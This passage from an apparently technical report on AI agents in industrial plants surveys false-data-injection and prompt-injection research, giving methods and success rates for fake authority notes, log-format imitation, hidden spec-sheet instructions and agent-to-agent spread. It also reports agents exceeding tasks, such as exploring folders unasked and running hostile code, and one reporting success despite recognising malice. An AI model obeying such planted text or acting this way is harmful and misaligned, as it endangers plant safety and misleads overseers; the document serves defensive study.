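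The water works is worse off than any of these. It has one flow sensor and one chlorine sensor for two unknown quantities, so m − n is zero. The estimate fits any pair of readings perfectly, so the test can never raise an alarm.

Liu and colleagues did not think such attacks would be easy. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and must alter meters that are mostly in protected places such as substations. They added that experienced operators might notice something odd. Their proof applies to a simplified, linear model of the grid.

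Later work has weakened some of these reservations. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the result to the nonlinear equations of alternating current. They treat the combinations of readings that physics allows as a surface. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from that surface, so false readings that stay on it look as consistent as true ones. The attacker also does not need to know the grid's layout. On simulated grids of 14 to 200 nodes, Xiao and Weng reconstructed the surface from past readings and the general form of the physical equations.

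They also note that utilities increasingly send measurements to outside analytics platforms, where the data may leak. A read-only AI agent behind a data diode cannot send anything to the controller, but the copies of plant data made for it could, if leaked, help an attacker work out which false readings would look right. For a plant as simple as the water works, a drawing of the pipes would be just as useful to the attacker.

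### Four agents reading one value

Comparing the reports of four agents will not reveal a false flow reading if all four took it from the same historian entry. Treat each agent's report as a meter, so that H is a column of four ones. If one agent misreads the flow, its report will differ from the other three. But an attacker who changes the single shared entry from 10 to 12 raises all four reports by 2. This alteration has the form Hc, so the residual stays at zero.

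In the basic layout of the water works, only the monitoring agent reads the historian. The other agents depend on its messages, so they add no evidence about the flow. If four independent witnesses each had a 10% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong once in 10,000 times, but if they all repeated one record with the same chance of error, they would all be wrong once in 10. Giving each agent a different language model might reduce shared reasoning errors, but it would not make the historian's record more accurate.

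Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested the same problem with an agent and a safety check in a simulated local electricity grid. The grid has 26 solar installations, whose output the operator caps to keep the voltage from rising too high. The safety check is a gate, a program that approves or blocks the agent's actions. When the agent asks to raise some of the caps, the gate calculates whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value. The agent and the gate use the same estimate of the grid's condition, which depends partly on data from the solar installations' cloud services.

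Xia falsified the solar data to disturb the residuals as little as possible, and put 1,654 requests through several gates. A gate that included the residual test approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Adding voltage readings from customers' electricity meters, which arrive through a separate channel, reduced this to 3.1%. The gate with meter readings also rejected 22% of the safe requests, and these were all within 1% of the limit.

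The residual test failed because there were few other measurements to check the solar data against. When the active power reading of a typical solar installation in this grid was changed, only about 1% of the change appeared in that reading's residual, compared with half for a meter in the pipe example.

How the gate used the independent readings mattered almost as much as having them. For example, if the voltage limit is 1.05 times nominal, the true voltage is 1.045, and false data has lowered the estimate to 1.03, a request might add 0.01. A gate that relies on the estimate predicts 1.04 and approves the request, while one that adds 0.01 to an independent reading predicts 1.055 and refuses it. When Xia fed the same four meter readings into the general estimate, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for direct comparison at the same rate of false rejections. The estimate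 probably performed worse because it blends a few true readings with many false ones.

Attackers who adapted to each gate did better. They got 20% of unsafe requests past the gate that compared readings directly, even after Xia had fixed a weakness they exposed, and 78% past the gate that blended them. The test was hard because the requests were deliberately close to the limit, but the study also assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the customers' meters. In a plant where every sensor reports through one controller, it may be difficult to find a channel that is similarly protected.

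Data can also be wrong without an attack. Xia reports that TwinGridShield, an earlier gate for grid agents, accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the power-line ratings in its records were 20% too high.

The same applies to a human in the loop. If an operator must approve each set-point change but sees only the historian values that misled the agents, the operator adds experience and common sense but no new evidence about the water.

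### Whether agents notice false readings

*Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* (Shrestha, Banda and colleagues, *Computers*, October 2025) describes the experiment closest to a factory with AI agents. The researchers, led from University West in Sweden, simulated a factory's temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity readings and had agents judge whether the factory was operating normally. They built the system in two software frameworks for agents, CrewAI and LangFlow. The CrewAI version had five agents, which monitored the sensors, responded to problems, simulated attacks, ran a detector and analysed the results. The LangFlow version had a single language-model step between input and output, and the researchers later moved it to a Python program because LangFlow's interface was too limited. Both versions used GPT-4o mini, a small model from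 2024.

The four types of attack were flooding the system with traffic, false data injection, replay, and adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to make a model misclassify them. In a generative adversarial network, one model learns to produce fake data and another learns to recognise it. The researchers used the second model as the detector and trained it only on normal readings, so that it would flag anything that differed from them.

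With no attacks, both versions classified everything correctly. Under attack and without the detector, neither version caught a single attack, and the language model often interpreted attack data as normal. Adding the detector gave these results:

| Measure | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of attacks caught) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were real attacks) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
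| Accuracy (share of all cases judged correctly) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AUC (chance that an attack scores as more suspicious than a normal case) | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the detector caught most attacks, but by their recall figures it caught half or fewer. They also give LangFlow's detection rate as 0.47 in the text and 0.43 in the results table. Their definition of detection rate is the same as recall, so 0.43 must be correct.

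The paper does not state how many cases were tested. CrewAI's recall, precision and accuracy are consistent with as few as 6 cases: 4 attacks, of which the detector caught 2, and 2 normal readings. LangFlow's are consistent with 10 cases: 7 attacks, of which it caught 3, and 3 normal readings. The true numbers may be larger. CrewAI's AUC of 0.95 requires at least 12 cases. With 6 cases, there are only 8 pairs of an attack and a normal reading to compare, and the nearest possible AUC rounds to 0.94. Even with 12 cases, catching one more attack would change the recall noticeably.

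The figures also imply that the two versions were tested on different proportions of normal cases and attacks. CrewAI's recall and accuracy are consistent with about one normal case for every two attacks, and LangFlow's with about three for every seven. Rounding cannot explain the difference. The finding that CrewAI performed better therefore has little support.

The paper presents its results as highlighting "the issue of attack surface increase" in connected industrial systems. The study could not have measured this because it never varied the number of connections. The version with more agents performed slightly better, but it also differed in its software and, apparently, its test cases. A proper test would keep the sensors, attacks and detector the same and add connections one at a time, much as Shen and colleagues did with exam questions.

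The remaining result, obtained without the detector, is believable but limited. A small language model that receives four numbers and has nothing to compare them with will probably not recognise a replay, since each replayed number is a normal value. A better model would face the same difficulty if it had only those numbers.

Agents can do better when they have a second source of data. Xia used Claude models as the agents, labelled each piece of data with its origin, and gave the models access to the customers' meters. The agents often compared the estimate with those meters without being told to. But they didn't have to check, and they approved unsafe requests because of a note the researcher had planted in their input and records that listed equipment on the wrong phase of the supply. When the independent gate's approval was compulsory, it blocked nearly all of these requests.

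Xia then offered agents the gate as a tool, and they used it in 93% to 100% of episodes. Making its use compulsory did not reduce violations further, because the remaining ones were requests the gate had wrongly approved. Reducing those would have required better evidence.

### Checks based on physics

Water, heat and electricity obey conservation laws, which can expose false readings even where no meter has a duplicate. At the water works, the chlorine the pump adds should roughly equal the flow times the chlorine level, which is 10 grams per hour at 10 m³ per hour and 1.0 mg per litre. In the tampered-sensor example, the historian would show that flow and chlorine level but a dose of 14 grams per hour, leaving 4 grams per hour unaccounted for. The monitoring agent has all three numbers and could compare them, but so could a few lines of ordinary code.

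The check has a weakness because water consumes some of the chlorine, and dirtier water consumes more. Heavy rain upstream could therefore also raise the dose from 10 to 14 grams while the level stays at 1.0. If the owner sets the alarm to tolerate this, an attack within the same margin can go undetected. An attacker who can also alter the flow reading can raise it to 14, and the three numbers will agree again. A second flow meter would then force the attacker to falsify three sensors.

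Engineers call such relations process invariants, and can derive them from the plant's design or have software extract them from past data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit in which extracted invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks that researchers had staged at SWaT. The missed attacks affected stages without meters or stayed within normal variation. Invariants can still work when knowledge of the plant is imprecise. *BALLAST* (2026) cites a learned detector that uses violations of conservation laws as inputs and tolerates errors of 15% in the hydraulic parameters. The paper also describes a trial at a real energy site, where comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms. That trial's evidence is stronger than most of the evidence here, which comes from simulations and testbeds.

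Detectors that learn a plant's normal behaviour have similar limits. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews earlier experiments in which falsifying a few of a dozen sensors could hide a real attack from a learned detector at SWaT. Replaying old readings, by contrast, worked poorly unless the attacker controlled nearly all the monitored values, presumably because old readings conflict with live ones. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a detector that performed well on a simulated 14-node grid caught only 26% of false data once the attacker adapted to it within the limits of the grid's physics. Detectors in the same paper also scored lower when tested only on data from after the training period. Many evaluations mix earlier and later data, so their published scores may be too high for a plant whose operation changes over time.

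A false reading that defeats one detector may not defeat another. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) makes this point about detectors that compare a plant with a running model of it. Some defences change the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *ROAM* (2026) describes schemes that keep reassigning the identification numbers of a grid's sensors, so that a matched set of false values ends up on the wrong sensors and looks like random errors. The water works has only two sensors, so these schemes would have almost nothing to reassign there.

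Some vendors propose reading the electrical signals directly at the sensors and actuators, without going through the controller or the network. In Cybersecurity Magazine, Hagai Galili, chief operating officer of the OT security company SIGA, argues that this gives a record of the process that AI agents "cannot manipulate". That claim is too strong. Direct signals would expose the intruder who alters chlorine values on their way to the historian, since the sensor's own signal would still be correct, but not someone who makes that signal false by tampering with the sensor itself. A technician with a handheld chlorine test at a downstream tap could catch both.

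## Instructions hidden in plant data

Plant databases also hold a lot of text, such as names for the readings, descriptions of alarms and notes that technicians leave for one another. A PLC ignores this text, but an AI agent reads it and may follow a sentence in it as if the plant's owner had given the order. Security researchers call it prompt injection when somebody places text in an agent's input and the agent obeys it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the text enters where users normally give the agent its task, and indirect if it arrives in material the agent reads while doing the task. Indirect injection is more likely in a plant, because outsiders often supply documents but can rarely type into an operator's screen.

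### False facts and injected instructions

An injected instruction differs from false data in that it changes what an agent tries to do rather than the facts it works from. When an intruder lowers the chlorine values in the historian, the control agent decides to raise the set-point, which would be sensible if the values were true. A correct reading would prevent that decision. But if a pump supplier's service bulletin contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to propose a set-point of 1.4, the maintenance agent may pass on that proposal even when every chlorine reading is correct. A second chlorine sensor would help against the false data but might not help against the injected instruction, because the proposal does not depend on a reading.

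False data can also lead the agent only to actions that some fact would seem to justify. By using an instruction instead, an attacker can try to make the agent do anything its tools allow, including actions unrelated to chlorine, such as emailing the plant's drawings to a stranger.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate the two

Older software had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send its own command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

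Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A model receives the owner's rules, the operator's question and the supplier's bulletin as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the bulletin as data, train the model to give the owner's rules priority, or run a detector over the text first. NCSC describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. They make the model less likely to obey instructions hidden in the bulletin, but they don't rule it out.

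The agency prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions on an outsider's behalf. The agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an injection, and considering doing without a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The water works has that option because its chlorine loop runs without a language model.

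### Where plants keep text and who can write it

| Source | Who normally writes it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tag names (labels for live values) | Control engineers, machine builders | Access to the server's configuration, or to a supplier that delivers configured equipment |
| Alarm descriptions | Control engineers | Engineering access, or control of a device whose own messages appear in the alarm |
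| Comments in controller programs | Programmers, suppliers of ready-made code | The engineering workstation, or a supplier's code library |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians, operators, contractors | A contractor's login |
| Supplier documents | Suppliers and their subcontractors | An account on the supplier's portal, or a convincing email |
| Security logs | Software that copies text from whoever connects | A connection to an exposed service, with no login |
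| Text seen by cameras | Anyone who puts up a sign or label | Access to something in view, such as a delivered crate |

Tag names are hard for an outsider to change, but agents rely on them heavily. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes an agent that builds a live model of a factory. The agent connects to servers that use OPC UA, a common standard for machine data, lists the tags they publish and links each tag to a part of the process, asking the operator when the match is unclear. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a system for controlling machines in ordinary language. It puts the names of the machine's variables into the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers train models to trust more than any other input. The same prompt can contain credentials for the machine's server, which an injected instruction might get the model to reveal.

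Maintenance notes are easier to write to and stay in the database for years. The agents in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) draw on technicians' annotations as well as machine data. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory with five years of maintenance logs, in which technicians have described the same pump failure in different words. A language model can find all of these entries because it searches by meaning. This helps the engineers, but it also means that a note an attacker plants about pump trouble is likely to turn up in most searches on the subject, however they are worded.

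Security logs are the easiest plant data for an outsider to write to. When a login fails, the software may record the attempted username, so an outsider can put text in the log without gaining access. Restricting who can edit the log does not prevent this, because the software itself writes the entry as part of its normal operation.

### Numbers without text and notes without commands

A Modbus register holds a 16-bit number, which is too small to contain a sentence. Changing that number is therefore false data injection, regardless of what an agent then does with it. But the agent usually receives the number in a record with a tag name, a unit and perhaps the name of the source.

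In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attacked the readings and the accompanying text separately. Their simulated grid controller tracked German electricity demand, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini wrote a one-sentence explanation of each action for the operator. First, the researchers added 600 megawatts to ten readings in a row. None of the 30 explanations mentioned anything odd, and GPT-4o called one of the controller's actions "a routine response". This result may not apply to false numbers in general, because the false readings moved the controller's estimate by less than 1% of the grid's capacity and the researchers had instructed the models not to focus on the mathematics. They also did not check whether a simple statistical test would have detected the change.

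The researchers then left the readings unchanged and put instructions in the text field that names each reading's source. Each of the three models followed at least one of five standard kinds of injection and revealed information from earlier in its prompt. The paper does not report the number of trials behind each result, and its table and chart are inconsistent for some results. Still, it suggests that an accurate reading can carry a hostile instruction in its label.

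A false maintenance note is the opposite case, with text but no command. Suppose a contractor writes that the chlorine sensor has read 0.4 too high since its last service. An agent that relies on this note will treat a reading of 1.0 as 0.6 and may raise the set-point to 1.4, although the sensor is accurate. The note acts as false data, because the agent is still trying to hold the chlorine at the right level. A filter for commands would not remove it. Comparing the dose with the flow might show that the note is false, because the pump would be adding enough chlorine for a level of 1.0.

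The contractor could also recommend raising the set-point by 0.4 until somebody replaces the sensor. Technicians routinely write such recommendations, and it becomes hard to tell information from instruction.

The nearest experiment, *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026), comes from office computing. It tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on three test applications. Acting as outsiders with no login, the researchers inserted text into the applications' fault records giving a false cause for the fault and suggesting a harmful repair. The agents chose that repair in 90% of 180 trials. They often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, which would make it more convincing to a human reviewer. When the researchers instead attached the harmful repair to ten standard injection phrases, the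 attack never worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the trials.

Pasquini and colleagues stopped all the attacks in their test by substituting a placeholder, such as a numbered username, for every field that an outsider could fill. The agents could still diagnose faults because the useful information was in the rest of the record. This method would suit a plant's security logs quite well, but not its maintenance notes, where the free text is the useful information.

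### Injection through security logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied language models that help security staff read logs. Each test used 200 generated log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. The researchers injected a line of text into the attack entries, in a field that an outsider could fill. GPT-4o mini then either labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. An injection succeeded if the output hid or downplayed the attack.

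Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled as harmless. A false claim to be a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when there were no defences. Text that imitated the log's formatting, as though the entry had ended and a verdict followed, worked on only 17% of labels but on 96% of summaries. These summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so a program that checked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

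Telling the model that the fields were untrusted data cut the success of false authority on labels from 68% to 15%, but imitation formatting still worked on 75% of summaries. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers reduced that to 38%. Across all tests, average success fell from 26.6% with no defences to 11.8% with the strongest. Two of the four kinds of text rarely worked even without defences, which lowers both averages. For the other two, success fell from about half to just under a quarter.

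The logs were artificial and imitated those of ordinary computer networks rather than industrial ones. The results are still relevant to plants, whose firewalls and remote-access servers produce similar records. None of the four agents at the water works reads security logs. If the owner added one that did, anyone who could reach a login page could insert text for it to read.

### Injection through specification sheets

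In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn artificial industrial documents into structured records for six purposes, including product data, chemical hazard summaries and maintenance work orders. The researchers either hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to override its task, omit something, falsify something, break the required format or leak information.

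The instructions worked in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. (The paper describes three versions of each instruction, which would make 4,500 trials, so it probably reports only two of them.) Instructions at the end of the prompt worked 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those in the document. The 57.0% figure is more relevant to the water works, because a pump supplier controls its own bulletins but not the maintenance agent's prompt.

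The choice of model made the largest difference. Injections succeeded in 10.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 84% to 90% with three small open models. This is a problem for plants that want to keep their data on site, because a small open model is often what they can run there.

Falsification was the most successful aim in all six tasks. It worked in 97% of the trials that produced maintenance work orders, the task most like the maintenance agent's. A dishonest supplier could print a false figure, but a hidden instruction is more useful when a person may also read the document, because the page can show the correct figure while the model records a different one. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the finished record with the source.

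Some of Claude Sonnet's outputs flagged the attack. One included a note that the document contained an instruction to change a price to one cent, and used the real price of $11,040. Another included a warning that a confidential reference number was out of place, but the warning repeated the number. Watson and colleagues scored the outputs by searching for signs of the planted text, so a warning that quoted a false figure might have counted as a successful attack. Some of the reported success rates, particularly for Claude Sonnet, could therefore be too high.

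### Injection through what robots see

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested whether injected text could lead to physical actions. In a simulated household kitchen, GPT-4o mini chose the actions of up to three robots doing jobs such as putting food in a fridge. The attacker wanted the robots to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave. In 252 runs, the researchers varied the wording of the injected text and placed it either in the task description or among a robot's observations, as if its camera had captured a notice on the wall.

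The system could not read text in images, so the researchers put the words directly into its observations. This assumes that text is read perfectly, so their success rates are an upper bound. In a factory, some of these attacks would fail because dirt, glare or a bad angle would make the text unreadable.

When the attacker's text was a plain command to break the objects, a single robot completed 50% of the attacker's steps if the command was in the task description and 20% if it was in the observations. The model was evidently somewhat less likely to follow text that came from the surroundings. But this protection disappeared when the text gave a plausible reason, in the form of a notice that the objects were contaminated. The robot then completed 60% of the steps if the notice was in the task description and 70% if it was in the observations.

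Longer attacks were harder to carry out through observations. The three wordings tried on both goals achieved an average of 63% of the two-step goal but only 15% of the four-step knife goal. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the model's planning stage never received the observations. But planted observations did change the plan in their later tests, so the reason is unclear.

Compromising one robot could affect the others. When only the first of two robots had the false notice in its observations, the second carried out at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs, and in three of five when the experiment was repeated. In a team of three, the second and third robots each did so in three of five runs. When only the last robot had the notice, the others were unaffected. This pattern probably arose because a single request to the model contained every robot's observations,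 and the model chose the actions in a fixed order. The water works' four agents don't share a prompt in this way, so the kitchen team is more like one agent with several cameras than like those four agents.

Giving each robot its own request reduced this spread from three runs in five to none. A more carefully written notice then got through in one run of five, via a memory the robots still shared. These samples are very small, and even a true rate of 40% could plausibly produce no cases in five runs.

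In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with injected text in the main experiment, the team completed both the attacker's goal and its own job, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack.

### What newer models resist

The simplest injections are much less effective than they once were. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, built from earlier published results, predicted that commands to ignore previous instructions would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model, but they hid none from GPT-4o mini. Text that poses as information or authority still works much better.

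| Experiment | Setting | Model | Plain command | Posing as fact or authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, labels | Artificial office logs | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 68% |
| Watson and colleagues | Artificial industrial documents | Claude Sonnet | 0% | 45% |
| Watson and colleagues | Artificial industrial documents | GPT-4o | 30% | 100% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Office computing test systems | GPT-4o; also GPT-4.1 for the last column | 0% | 90% |
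| Nagaraja and colleagues, observations | Simulated kitchen | GPT-4o mini | 20% of steps | 70% of steps |

The rows measure success differently, so only the comparisons within each row mean much, but these all point in the same direction. Developers have trained models to reject well-known phrases, but a corrected figure or a suggested repair looks like the material the agent is meant to use. A maintenance agent that rejected all such text would be useless. Better models help, but GPT-4.1 still accepted the false repairs in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models now available may do better.

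Tests with real industrial software are rarer. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a post on a personal blog about OT security, veganmosfet (2025) connected Claude Sonnet 4 to WinCC Unified, Siemens's supervisory system, and asked it only to summarise an email. The model wrote the summary, but it also followed a hidden instruction in the email and issued a call to change a pump's tag. In a later post, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (2025), the same blogger tested several models in an agent that could read web pages and was connected to a SCADA application, and reported that all of them failed.

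One person ran these demonstrations on software that was not connected to a plant, and they don't show how often such an attack would work. They do make it plausible that an email could lead directly to a write command when one agent can both read mail and change tags. At the water works no agent does both, so a hidden instruction in a supplier's document would also have to influence the control agent.

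## Messages between agents

A false claim or hidden instruction in a pump bulletin can reach the control agent only through another agent's message. An attacker with access to the network between the agents may be able to interfere with the messages directly, without using the bulletin.

### Four ways a channel can fail

| Failure | Example at the water works | Do signatures stop it? |
|---|---|---|
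| Impersonation | An intruder writes to the control agent in the monitoring agent's name and reports chlorine at 0.6 mg per litre | Yes, unless the intruder has the agent's secret key |
| Alteration in transit | The monitoring agent reports 1.0, and an intruder changes it to 0.6 on the way | Yes, with the same exception |
| Misled agent | The maintenance agent accepts a false claim from a bulletin and proposes a set-point of 1.4 | No |
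| Delay or loss | The monitoring agent's warning about excess chlorine arrives an hour late or never | No, but numbered messages can reveal a gap |

To sign a message, the sending software uses a secret key to compute a short code, called a signature, from the text. The receiving software checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed, and nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature. Ordinary software runs the check before the text reaches the language model, so clever wording cannot affect the result.

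An intruder could still replay a genuine signed report, so the signed text has to include a time or a serial number. With serial numbers, the control agent can also tell that message 41 is missing, but only once message 42 arrives. It will notice that all messages have stopped only if it expects reports at fixed intervals and treats silence as a fault.

None of this helps when someone has misled a genuine agent. The software signs whatever text the model produces, so the maintenance agent's proposal to raise the set-point to 1.4 carries a valid signature. Li and colleagues write that authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not whether its content is true.

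In a similar test for *Prompt Infection*, an early study of hostile text that spreads from agent to agent, Lee and Tiwari (2024) put the sending agent's name in front of every message. This reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. The labels were unsigned but all accurate, so the result suggests that knowing the sender gives little protection by itself. The labels worked much better alongside other precautions. When the researchers also marked agents' text with a special symbol, no attacks succeeded. However, they had written the attacks by hand, and one variant had already beaten the symbol alone 76% of the time.

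*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports a much better result for signatures. In its six-agent system for analysing financial documents, the success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8% when the agents signed each message and attached a provenance record of the agents and tasks that contributed to it. But the attacker in this paper controls only what the agents read, so a hostile message would come from a genuine agent and carry a valid signature. The paper attributes the improvement to injected instructions being unable to forge signatures, which would matter only if the researchers had inserted the hostile messages from outside.

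One of the paper's four message attacks floods the receiver with text until the receiver's own instructions no longer fit in its context window. The paper does not claim that signatures prevent this attack, but it succeeded less often with them. Its success rate was 28% without signatures and at most about 11% with them, given that the four attacks then averaged 2.8%. The provenance records may explain part of the improvement, because a receiver could use them to reject any proposal that began with an outside document. At the water works, that rule would block every repair the maintenance agent proposes.

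### Borrowed authority

If a message from the maintenance agent leads the control agent to change a set-point, the request reaches the gateway under the control agent's permissions and passes every access check. The supplier's text has in effect gained the control agent's write access, making the control agent a confused deputy.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three popular software frameworks for groups of agents. In each group, some agents could read files or web pages and others could run programs. The researchers prepared a page whose text imitated an error report, and a user asked the group to open it. The agent that read the page passed the text on as the status of its task, and the group then tried to fix the supposed error by running the attacker's program.

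By the paper's averages, the program ran in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and how it coordinated the agents. Simple averages of the figures in its results table are mostly higher, at about 49% to 77%. Results for individual models ranged from 2% to 100%. Standard injection phrases worked at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the researchers asked for it directly, but the web-page attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials in the groups that used GPT-4o.

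The attack worked because agents rely on status reports to decide what to do next. Triedman and colleagues distinguish these reports from an agent's findings, and a filter that checks only the findings would miss the reports. An example would be a message to the control agent that the chlorine sensor has failed calibration and the set-point needs correcting.

One agent's caution often did not protect the group. In several runs with Crew AI, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinating agent, which then ordered the coding agent to run it. In a run with AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write hostile code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and another agent then executed it. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security,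 argues that fixing individual agents' weaknesses does not solve problems that arise between them, and these runs support that view.

Limiting each agent's tools does not prevent borrowed authority either. When *Beyond Single-Model Injection* restricted its agents to the tools their roles required, attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time. The water works already has this restriction, since only the control agent can use the gateway. The restriction does limit the damage, because an attacker who persuades the control agent can change set-points, whereas the agents in the code experiments could run any program.

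### Channels missing from the network plan

Suppose the owner keeps the four agents separate but lets them all read and write maintenance tickets. The control agent might need the tickets to know which pumps are out of service. Each agent can now leave text for the other three, which creates 12 channels, as many as if all four could message each other directly. The network plan doesn't show these channels, only a link from each agent to the ticket server.

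Shared files work the same way, and agents may find files that nobody mentioned to them. In one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file. After finishing, the agents explored the folder without being asked, found one of the researchers' hostile files and ran the program in it.

Text in a ticket or file also lasts longer than a message. If the maintenance agent copies a false claim into a ticket, the control agent may read it months later, after the supplier has corrected the bulletin. The ticket system will probably name the maintenance agent as the author, which is accurate but doesn't show where the claim came from.

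Even the treatment process can carry information between agents. If the control agent raises the set-point to 1.4, the historian records a target and a reading of 1.4. The monitoring agent sees that the two match and may conclude that the operator wanted this level, unless it has a record of who changed the set-point and why.

An agent's private memory can also keep a hostile message in circulation. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of agents that talked in pairs and recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by a language model's importance score. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average score of 1.9 out of 10, and the text disappeared after three rounds. When the researchers reworded it to influence the scoring, it received 10 out of 10 and spread to the whole town.

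Sharing memory did not consistently make groups of agents safer in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), even though it lets every agent see what the others are doing. In six combinations of task and network, users asked GPT-4o agents for something harmful, and the researchers counted how often the agents completed the request. With more shared information, the rate fell consistently in one combination, rose in two and showed no clear change in three.

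### Two simple models of spread

Suppose a false claim has to pass from a bulletin to the maintenance agent, from there to the planning agent, and finally to the control agent. If each agent accepts it with probability 0.5, the claim gets through with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

This assumes that the three decisions are independent, that each agent receives the claim once and passes it on unchanged, and that no other route exists. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, especially if all three agents use the same language model. In the extreme case they all accept or all refuse, and the probability rises to 0.5. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.125 probability of success, has about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once.

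Lee and Tiwari's experiments with chains of agents fit the model's basic logic. When each agent read only its predecessor's output, one agent that ignored the hostile text was enough to stop it. When the agents shared a full message history, the text could bypass that agent. Attack success rates were about 20% lower without the shared history.

In a large network, a misled agent can mislead several others. If it messages k agents and each accepts the message with probability p, it misleads kp new agents on average. The number of newly misled agents tends to shrink each round until the spread stops if kp is below 1, while the spread tends to continue if kp is above 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

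With p = 0.2 and k = 3, kp is 0.6, and one misled agent leads to an average of 2.5 misled agents in total, including itself. Raising k to 6 raises kp to 1.2, so adding links can turn a claim that fades into one that spreads, even though each agent is as sceptical as before. At kp = 1.2, a claim that starts with one misled agent still dies out by chance about 63% of the time.

This model fits the water works badly. It assumes that each misled agent sends its messages once, and only to agents the claim has not yet reached, which is reasonable only when the network is much larger than k. In a plant with four agents, k cannot exceed 3, and after one round there may be no agents left to mislead. The model also counts all misled agents, whereas the chlorine dose depends only on the control agent. With p = 0.2 and all four agents connected, kp is 0.6 and the model predicts that the claim will fade.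 But the maintenance agent has a 20% chance of persuading the control agent directly, and the routes through the other two agents raise the total chance that the control agent is misled to about 27%.

Agents that keep talking also get more than one chance to accept a claim. If each message has a 20% chance of being accepted, at least one of ten will be accepted 89% of the time. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an infection model to logs of attacks on groups of agents in AutoGen, CAMEL, LangChain and MetaGPT. The fitted recovery rate for misled agents was 0.01 or lower in every group, and the attacks' final success rates were 94% or more. In groups this small, being below the threshold would offer little reassurance.

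Lee and Tiwari's towns, with 10 to 50 agents, are closer to the large network the model describes. The hostile text spread quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer agents were left to reach. It took about 5 rounds to reach all 10 agents in the smallest town and about 11 to reach all 50 in the largest.

### Chains, hubs and meshes

Researchers mostly compare chains, hubs and meshes. A hub connects all the other agents to one central agent, while a mesh connects every agent to every other.

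*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when messages between agents are altered in transit. The researchers placed a hostile language model on the channel leading to one agent, where it read incoming messages and replaced them with its own instructions. All the agents used GPT-4o. In one test, a group of agents answered biology questions while the attacker tried to change the answer in a specified way.

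The table gives attack success rates from this and three other studies. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Chain | Hub | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, biology questions in AutoGen | The channel to one agent | 93% | – | 44% |
| Li and colleagues, customer service | One channel at a time | 35% | – | 10% |
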